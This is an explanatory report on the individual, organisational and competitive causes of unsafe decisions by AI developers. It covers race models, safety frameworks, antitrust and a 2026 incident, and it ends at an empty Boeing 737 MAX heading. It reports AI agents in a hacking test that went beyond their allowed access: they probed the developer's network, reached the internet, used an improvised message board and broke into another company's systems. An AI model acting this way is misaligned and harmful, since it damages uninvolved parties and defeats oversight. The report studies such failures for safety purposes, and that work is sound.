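# Why AI developers make unsafe decisions: individual, organisational and societal causes

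## What an unsafe decision is and where its causes can lie

AI developers are organisations that train and deploy advanced AI systems, such as language models and self-driving software. Their staff decide which models to train, how to test them, when to release them and what to do when something looks wrong. Research on why some of these decisions are unsafe draws on psychology, the sociology of organisations and safety science, which studies how accidents happen in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

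Such research has to explain decisions like one made at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2026. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) probing the company's internal network during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report that August, staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that the run did not have to stop. Two weeks later, after an outage and a restart of the tests, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The people involved were capable, and the purpose of the test was to find out how dangerous the models were.

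### Decisions and outcomes

An unsafe decision is a choice that accepts more risk of serious harm than the organisation could justify from what it knew, or could readily have found out, at the time. Whether harm followed makes no difference. The definition includes what the organisation could have found out because otherwise ignorance would excuse any decision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had already noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. Whether the advice of June 27 was unsafe depends partly on how easily the staff on call could have learned of this. OpenAI concludes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight", which leaves open whether the signals were strong enough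 at the time.

The outcome alone can't settle the matter, because good decisions sometimes end badly and bad ones usually end well.

| | No harm followed | Harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | Staff stop a test after an alarm, find nothing wrong and restart it. Afterwards the pause looks like wasted time. | A developer tests a model for every danger it has reason to expect, then releases it, and users hit upon another. Afterwards the release looks reckless. |
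| Unsafe decision | Staff let a test run on after an alarm they do not understand, and the agents happen to do nothing worse. Afterwards the choice looks like good judgement. | Staff let the same test run on, and the agents break into another company. Afterwards the mistake looks obvious. |

Outcomes can be a misleading guide to which decisions were unsafe. Suppose a developer makes 2,000 risky decisions, of which 200 are unsafe and 1,800 are sound. If 1 in 20 of the unsafe decisions and 1 in 200 of the sound ones lead to an accident, there will be 10 accidents from unsafe decisions and 9 from sound ones. Someone who worked back from the accidents would find almost as many sound decisions as unsafe ones, and would miss the other 190 unsafe decisions.

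People still judge decisions by their outcomes, a habit psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it with undergraduates in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Their first experiment had only 20 participants, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Participants read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain who could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The man (or, in some versions, his physician) decides to go ahead. Some participants learned that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and everyone then rated the decision itself. Participants rated the same decision between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success, a large effect by the usual conventions of psychology. Even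 people who said that outcomes should not count showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

Hindsight bias affects a different judgement: how likely the event looked beforehand. Once people know that something happened, they overestimate how foreseeable it was because, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), they do not realise how far the event has changed their view of the world. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced the standard experiments in 1975. Attempts to replicate them have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed ones. Both failed replications added a measure of depressive symptoms, and they may be two write-ups of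 one study.

OpenAI's timeline now shows the June 27 alert as one step in a series of events that ended at Hugging Face, but the staff on call saw the alert without the rest of the series. To judge their decision fairly, we have to set aside how the events ended and ask whether the information they had at the time was enough to act on.

### Which decisions, and who makes them

This report covers developers' decisions about whether to start a training run, test a model with its safeguards off, let staff use it, release it, or continue after a warning.

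Release decisions tend to have the clearest chain of command. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Executives and heads of research usually decide on large training runs because these use so much computing power. They can also stop training. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

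Decisions lower in the organisation are usually made less formally. Research teams commonly decide how to run a test, including whether to switch safeguards off, which can be reasonable because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. Research or product managers often decide who inside the company may use an unreleased model. This internal use can itself test the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by the company's own staff exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed, after which the company paused access.

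Whoever is on duty often has to decide whether to continue after a warning. OpenAI's planned changes after the Hugging Face incident included clarifying who has the right to pause or end an activity when models misbehave. OpenAI also now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop to those who want to proceed.

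So the most formal check comes at release, while the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The *Preparedness Framework* does apply during development, but only to models that cross its highest threshold of danger.

### Three levels of cause

The causes of an unsafe decision can lie in a person, in the organisation, or in the market, state and society around it. A person may believe that a test environment is sealed when it is not, or may fear looking alarmist in front of colleagues. An organisation may reward launches with bonuses, or its reporting lines may separate the people who notice a problem from those who can stop the work. Outside the organisation, a rival may be about to release a stronger model, or the law may leave developers to check themselves.

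Teams, managers and boards belong to the organisation, but the levels are not perfectly separate. A manager's targets and authority are organisational causes, but the manager's judgement on a particular evening is an individual one. The law, a societal influence, sets many of a board's duties. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates micro, meso and macro levels, but its micro level covers norms between people more than individual psychology.

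This report covers individual, organisational and societal causes because the most visible cause of an accident may not be the only one. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that investigators who follow a chain of events back from an accident tend to settle on a technical fault or an operator's error and overlook the conditions behind it. Dobbe's example is a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the road and the driver died. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white trailer against a bright sky. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, acknowledged the human errors but also found that Tesla's design, chosen well before the journey began, had let drivers disengage from driving for long periods.

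People can accept this view whatever they think of AI's ultimate dangers. Kroll and colleagues reject speculation about catastrophe from future AI as a frame because they think it distracts from how harm arises in existing systems. *Organizational Risks*, a chapter from a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, starts from concern about such a catastrophe. Yet both works trace disasters to the habits and structure of organisations and recommend close attention to near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

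They do disagree about Chernobyl. *Organizational Risks* presents the 1986 reactor explosion as proof that catastrophes can happen without competitive pressure. Kroll and colleagues point to the Soviet leadership's hurry to build reactors and to the factory quotas that delayed a planned safety test until night. The two accounts are compatible if a state plan can put people under as much time pressure as competition can.

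### Latent conditions

The British psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account of how distant causes come to affect a decision. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and broken rules of people in direct contact with a system, and their effect is usually immediate and brief. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and senior managers introduced earlier, sometimes by many years and not always by mistake. They can provoke errors, as understaffing and time pressure do, or leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts.

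Reason held that nearly every accident combines active failures with latent conditions. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with harm getting through only when the holes line up. On this view, it is unsurprising that capable people make bad decisions. "It is often the best people who make the worst mistakes," Reason wrote. Individual slips are hard to predict, but an organisation can look for its latent conditions and repair them before an accident happens.

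OpenAI's incident fits the scheme fairly well. The acts at the sharp end were the advice of June 27 and the decision to resume testing on July 7, when the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board. Older choices lay behind both. The company had long monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had focused on models its staff used for coding and less on research and testing. It had also left some doubt about who could stop what. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate knowing exactly what the monitor had to catch, so some caution seems fair.

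Kroll and colleagues object that the Swiss cheese model treats failures as random, when risk depends on the structure of the system and accidents can happen even while every part works as intended. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* also notes the model's emphasis on chance over deliberate action. This criticism applies more to the image of the cheese than to Reason's own account, since he wrote in the same article that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people.

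Still, counting layers of defence can overstate safety when one cause can weaken several layers. Four independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in 10,000. If a single rushed deadline weakens all four, the true figure could be closer to one in ten.

### The evidence and its limits

Outsiders seldom see these decisions as they happen, and much of what they know comes from post-mortems, in which organisations describe their own failures and choose what to include. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's 37-page report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. OpenAI also chose to focus on technical lessons while it continued to review its response process separately, and its narrative of June 27 covers the decision not to stop in one sentence.

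Outside investigators are more independent, but the developer may still limit what they examine. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, wrote 91 pages on the incident and had about 1,300 agent transcripts to work from. Forlini reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period began ten days after the on-call staff gave their advice.

Investigators also bring their own theory of how accidents happen, and this theory shapes their results, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*. For example, Reason wrote that the Chernobyl operators violated procedures and switched off safety systems, whereas Kroll and colleagues write that investigators found no specific departure from procedure by the operators.

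Insiders can reveal what official accounts leave out. Kroll and colleagues cite Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, who testified in 2021 that the company had systematically ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram and the mental health of teenage girls. But a witness sees only part of a company, and people who come forward may differ from those who stay quiet.

Published policies are easier to get, but they record what a developer intends to do, which may differ from what it does under pressure. They also change quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. eWeek reported that by August the company was rewriting its safety rules.

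Experiments such as the one on the heart operation can isolate a single cause because each participant reads a randomly chosen version. But the participants are judging a paragraph about a stranger, with no deadline and no job at stake.

The remaining evidence is the long record of other industries, which is far richer than anything on AI. The main argument for applying its lessons to AI is that accident reports point to similar causes across industries, according to *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) use the Challenger space shuttle, the Three Mile Island reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX to study how departures from safety standards come to count as normal when nothing bad has followed. They argue that this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. They also acknowledge that the cases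 show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

Barkett and colleagues chose these disasters because investigators had documented them exhaustively, and investigators mostly examine cases where harm has occurred. A company with the same deadlines and muddled reporting lines but no accident is unlikely to appear in their records.

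## Competition between developers and between states

Competition also affects developers that have never had an accident, so researchers have studied it mostly with mathematical models and, more recently, with games in which people take the role of rival companies.

Competition can lead even careful developers to release models before testing them as much as they would like. Suppose a developer is considering another month of tests before a release. The delay would cost it a month's revenue even without rivals, and with rivals it could also lose its lead, customers, investors and staff. The extra month may also improve safety less than the developer hopes, because a rival can release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. The rival faces the same choice and can reason the same way, so both may release early even though both would have preferred that everyone wait.

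Concern about safety can even become a reason to hurry if a developer thinks its rivals are less careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that declining to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast was reckless. He also accepted that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), also expresses concern about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

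### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this reasoning into a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

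Every team gets a payoff of 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever the others do, so teams gain little from skimping on safety.

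Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, this has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to the team and a loss is worth s(1 − e), because the rival's AI also works with probability s. The difference is s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ.
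- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

The team keeps cutting safety as long as the gain outweighs the loss. Safety therefore settles where s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(n·e), or total safety if that number is above 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, safety settles at 0.5 for two teams and 0.2 for five, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Five teams can't stay at total safety because a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 gains 0.01 from the better chance of winning and loses only 0.002 from the added danger. The two amounts match only when safety has fallen to 0.2. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own cuts, while the gain from cutting stays the same.

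The teams gain nothing from the added danger, because they all cut safety by the same amount and each still wins as often as before. In the two-team race, each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 under total safety to 0.25. Both would do better if they agreed to be safe, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement.

Surprisingly, the danger grows when teams learn about capabilities. These are the chances of disaster in the same example, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

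| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% |

When every team's capability is public, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. At e = 1, the second team has nothing to lose, so it would drop all its precautions if that would let it win. A leader who is ahead by 0.1 therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.1 to stay ahead. With five teams, the average gap between the top two is only 1/6, which leaves a 5/6 chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, because they expect to lose and so risk little by skipping precautions, but sometimes they win.

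### Changing the assumptions

In the model, there is one winner, greater safety always means slower development, and a disaster harms everyone equally. All three assumptions are open to question.

Several AI developers have paying customers at the same time, so coming second may not be a total loss. In the model, a shared market would mean a lower e. If e were 0.5 instead of 1, two teams that didn't know any team's capabilities would choose total safety, and five such teams would choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Developers' safety choices therefore depend heavily on how much they think they would lose by coming second, whether or not they are right.

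In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader challenged Armstrong on the second assumption, arguing that teams have to make a system safe in some respects for it to work in the real world at all. This is true of some precautions, and developers have a commercial reason to take them, since few customers want an agent that deletes their files. But the model still applies to precautions that bring no commercial benefit, such as weeks of testing for a danger that users may never meet.

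The third assumption probably makes the model too optimistic. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and much of the harm fell on that company, which had no part in the test. A developer has less reason to be cautious than the teams in the model if it can survive its own accident while outsiders bear the damage.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each wants the prize for arriving early, but counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that sets the same pace for all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one developer slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the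 industry gets much less of the benefit.

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then calculated how much they would have to care about the prize to do so. They would have to care a great deal, since impatience and shared danger together explained less than a tenth of the pressure to race at that point. The calculation does not show that developers do care that much.

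Developers in Gan's model choose one speed and keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises steadily as research and institutions improve. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome among strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms can hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, and the firms' expectations of each other can determine which occurs.

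Competition therefore need not end in a race. However, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, so they could still race when the danger is far too high for everyone else.

In their model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowledge is dangerous because teams choose their level of safety only once and can't respond to a rival's choice. Developers today make many successive decisions and can react to each other's releases, so the newer model seems closer to their situation on this point. Knowing that a rival is close behind may still tempt a leader to hurry, but without some knowledge of what its rivals are doing, no developer can tell whether those rivals are also holding back.

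### Race games with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran a company that competed against one other company. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development and could see each other's previous choices.

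An unsafe choice moved a player's company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. It also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, but anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had made the unsafe choice in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

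Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that players would be safer under a 90% maximum than under a 60% one, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction came true. The 10% group, which they added later, did play unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regressions support this one.)

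The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so, which fits the idea that shortcuts spread from one competitor to another. However, in a separate analysis that allowed each pair its own baseline, the estimate shrank by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some pairs may simply have been more aggressive from the start.

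The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks when both sides had just played safe, but this result was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These players may also have had a reason other than fear. Under the rules, only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for unsafe development at no risk.

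Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge a more basic limit of the design. Every player had a rival and the competition was the same in every group, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. In addition, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has since extended the game to more than two companies, but its players were language models, which followed more extreme strategies than people did.

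### The pressures of 2026

Insiders' accounts lack the controls of an experiment, but they come from people closer to the actual decisions. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risks, The Irish Times carried a New York Times report based on conversations with a dozen employees at several AI companies, some of whom were urging their executives to pause. The report described three pressures against pausing: OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to list on the stock market within a year, they feared antitrust action if they agreed to slow down together, and Chinese start-ups had produced competitive models.

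A company about to list on the stock market has to persuade investors that it will grow, which makes it harder to delay a release or stop a training run. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* put the expected value of Anthropic's listing at more than two trillion dollars. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, called the race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

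This is good evidence of an incentive, but showing that a listing changed a particular decision would require internal records that companies rarely publish. The incentive also did not stop Anthropic from calling for a slowdown while it was preparing to list. Karpf noted, though, that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A company that is ahead has less to lose from a slowdown that binds everyone.

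**Antitrust law.** The common rule that works well in Gan's model may be illegal if competitors agree on it. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could see a joint slowdown as a restriction of output, like a cartel's agreement to produce less. If the court decided that the agreement had no other purpose, the agreement would be automatically illegal, and safety reasons would be unlikely to make it legal. If the slowdown was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

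Amodei had asked for government support for this reason, including a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Six days after his essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow improvements to their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. The accusation is unproven, but the lawsuit may well make executives more reluctant to discuss a slowdown, even in public.

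US officials offered developers limited reassurance about antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The worry is that large developers could use safety rules to keep out smaller ones. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had nevertheless approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption by October.

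Other current and former officials argued that existing law already allows companies to work together on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but adds that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The government also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but officials withdrew them in December 2024 and had issued no replacement by the summer of 2026, according to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*.

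The fear therefore seems reasonable for agreements about speed, but much less so for sharing warnings or test results. It also explains only why developers fail to act together, and OpenAI did not need a rival's consent to stop its own test on June 27.

**Rivalry with China.** States face the same problem as companies, but no government above them can impose a common rule. US President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). In the 2013 model, this is a belief that e is close to 1. Amodei wanted to slow down but also to preserve the American lead, partly through tighter controls on advanced chip exports to China (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

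The New Indian Express column criticised this combination using a two-player model from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The model has four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the other side sprints to catch up. According to the column, the sprint ends when the side that is behind comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect. The column also argued that a limit on AI systems' self-improvement would be very hard to verify, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions.

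It is also doubtful that there is a single prize to win. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the rivalry as one between two identical players, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be in the race too. But leaders who believe that the winner takes everything will act on that belief even if it is false.

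Rivalry between states affects developers partly by making governments less willing to regulate them. On September 29, 2026, the White House and six leading AI and chip companies signed an accord on monitoring, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and refused to slow the industry, saying "we're leading by a lot", according to Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to ‘self-police’*. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, audits can reduce the danger at a given pace, but each developer still gains just as much from going faster.

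Rivalry may also change how people argue inside a company. Barkett and colleagues contend that commercial competition and the US–China contest have shifted the burden of proof onto those who want to wait. A researcher who asks for a delay has to show that a danger is real, and colleagues who want to continue can point to a rival's visible progress.

### The case that caution pays

Competition can also reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the race to the bottom "very real" but also describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract good staff and rivals copy those practices to keep up. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect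 among customers, and writes that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is strong.

Customers can punish unsafe decisions only if they find out about them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a market that developers share in proportion to their speed, but where one that skips precautions may be exposed and lose all its customers. Suppose that skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed. Against one careful rival, its share of the market rises from a half to two-thirds. If precautions had no direct cost, caution would be the better choice only when the chance of exposure was above one in four.

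Few unsafe decisions are likely to carry that high a chance of exposure, because most don't lead to an accident. If customers found out only through accidents, and 1 unsafe decision in 20 caused one, the careless developer would still expect to win about 63% of the market. Independent evaluators with access to companies' internal operations, who could publish their findings, would improve the careful developer's odds.

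A separate argument is that a developer can cut back on capability research without losing much time. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the share of its computing power spent on this research reaches the end of the race after about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is only four months because its stock of computers keeps growing, and because doubling the computing power for research less than doubles the speed of progress. A four-month delay might be worthwhile for society if it made the system safer, but it could decide who wins when the developer has close rivals, and the developers in Gan's model care a great deal about winning.

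Competition gives developers less reason to avoid short delays. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in the race despite the training pauses of 2026. Stopping a single test overnight after an alarm sets a developer back far less than a training pause, so competition alone is a weak explanation for letting the test continue. It is a stronger explanation if it has already shaped what the staff on duty think their managers want.

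## Safety rules that developers write for themselves

Rules could restrain AI developers under pressure from rivals to hurry, but developers have written most of the rules on dangerous capabilities themselves. They publish these rules as safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and eight of the frameworks included conditions for halting development.

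Following its own safety framework may delay a company's releases and reduce its sales. That company also writes the rules, tests its models against them, judges the results and can amend the rules. At each of these steps it can make the rules less demanding, even when it acts in good faith. When the evidence is unclear, people find it easier to accept an interpretation that lets work continue than one that delays it by six months.

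Frameworks can still change what a company does. Anthropic (2026) reports that its Responsible Scaling Policy led it to build better filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic is assessing its own policy, but it did begin using the stronger safeguards in May 2025.

### Where the rules can give way

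A developer drafting safety rules first decides which dangers the rules will cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A danger qualifies only if it meets five criteria. Two of these are that OpenAI can measure the danger and that it threatens severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

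The 2025 version dropped persuasion, although OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that much of the problem needed solutions at the level of society. This explanation is coherent, but it relies partly on criteria that OpenAI wrote itself. OpenAI kept separate restrictions on political uses of its products.

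OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it wanted because it was updating its models more often. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. If a model scores lower, the company's Safety Advisory Group can end the assessment without a deeper investigation. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

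Outsiders may also be unable to check the results. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed basing industry-wide thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It published its models' scores but calculated them with internal code that nobody else could verify. Outside access is improving, however. In November OpenAI agreed to give four independent organisations "deep access" to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

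Test results rarely settle whether a model is too dangerous. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be more informative, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Anthropic reports that it has applied the stricter safeguards when the risk was unclear.

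Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic itself argued its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

OpenAI's rule for its most dangerous models also leaves a lot to judgement. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the threshold and which safeguards are adequate. In August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical for hacking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping many related projects on hold until they met a tougher security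 standard. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described safeguards for release.

So the rule had some effect. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. By November the company was offering GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The decision to offer it may therefore have been sound, but the framework left that judgement to OpenAI.

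All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. The rules need some flexibility because AI changes quickly. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were mostly chatbots. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from 2026.

But a company that can amend a rule at any time can do so just as the rule becomes burdensome, or put off writing the hardest part. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. The company was still rewriting the document when Astra appeared to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

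### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how much the framework binds OpenAI. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for its users. They classified the clauses that apply to OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee by whether they demanded, requested, encouraged, allowed, discouraged or refused an action. They also compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk.

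One analysis found that the framework requests systematic testing in only three of the 24 categories and requires it in none. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, controls the resources for testing and can make decisions without the group, though the board can reverse them.

The finding that the framework demands nothing depends heavily on the method. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework is only a PDF file, but by that standard no company policy could demand anything. They are also inconsistent, because they conclude that the same PDF "refuses" to let the advisory group block the leadership, even though they reserve that word for constraints that nobody can work around. The count of 24 categories may also mislead because, as they acknowledge, OpenAI tests its models for bias, deception and other problems outside the framework.

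Their point about who decides is stronger because it comes straight from the text. A staff member who wants to delay a release can't rely on the framework if the chief executive disagrees and the board does nothing. The Astra pause shows that a policy without guarantees can still influence a company, at least when the company's leaders want to follow it.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more mixed. It praised the 2025 version for its clearer structure and for covering the danger that a model misbehaves while OpenAI's own staff are using it. But it concluded that the framework wasn't "much of a commitment" because it did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards.

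### The Boeing 737 MAX

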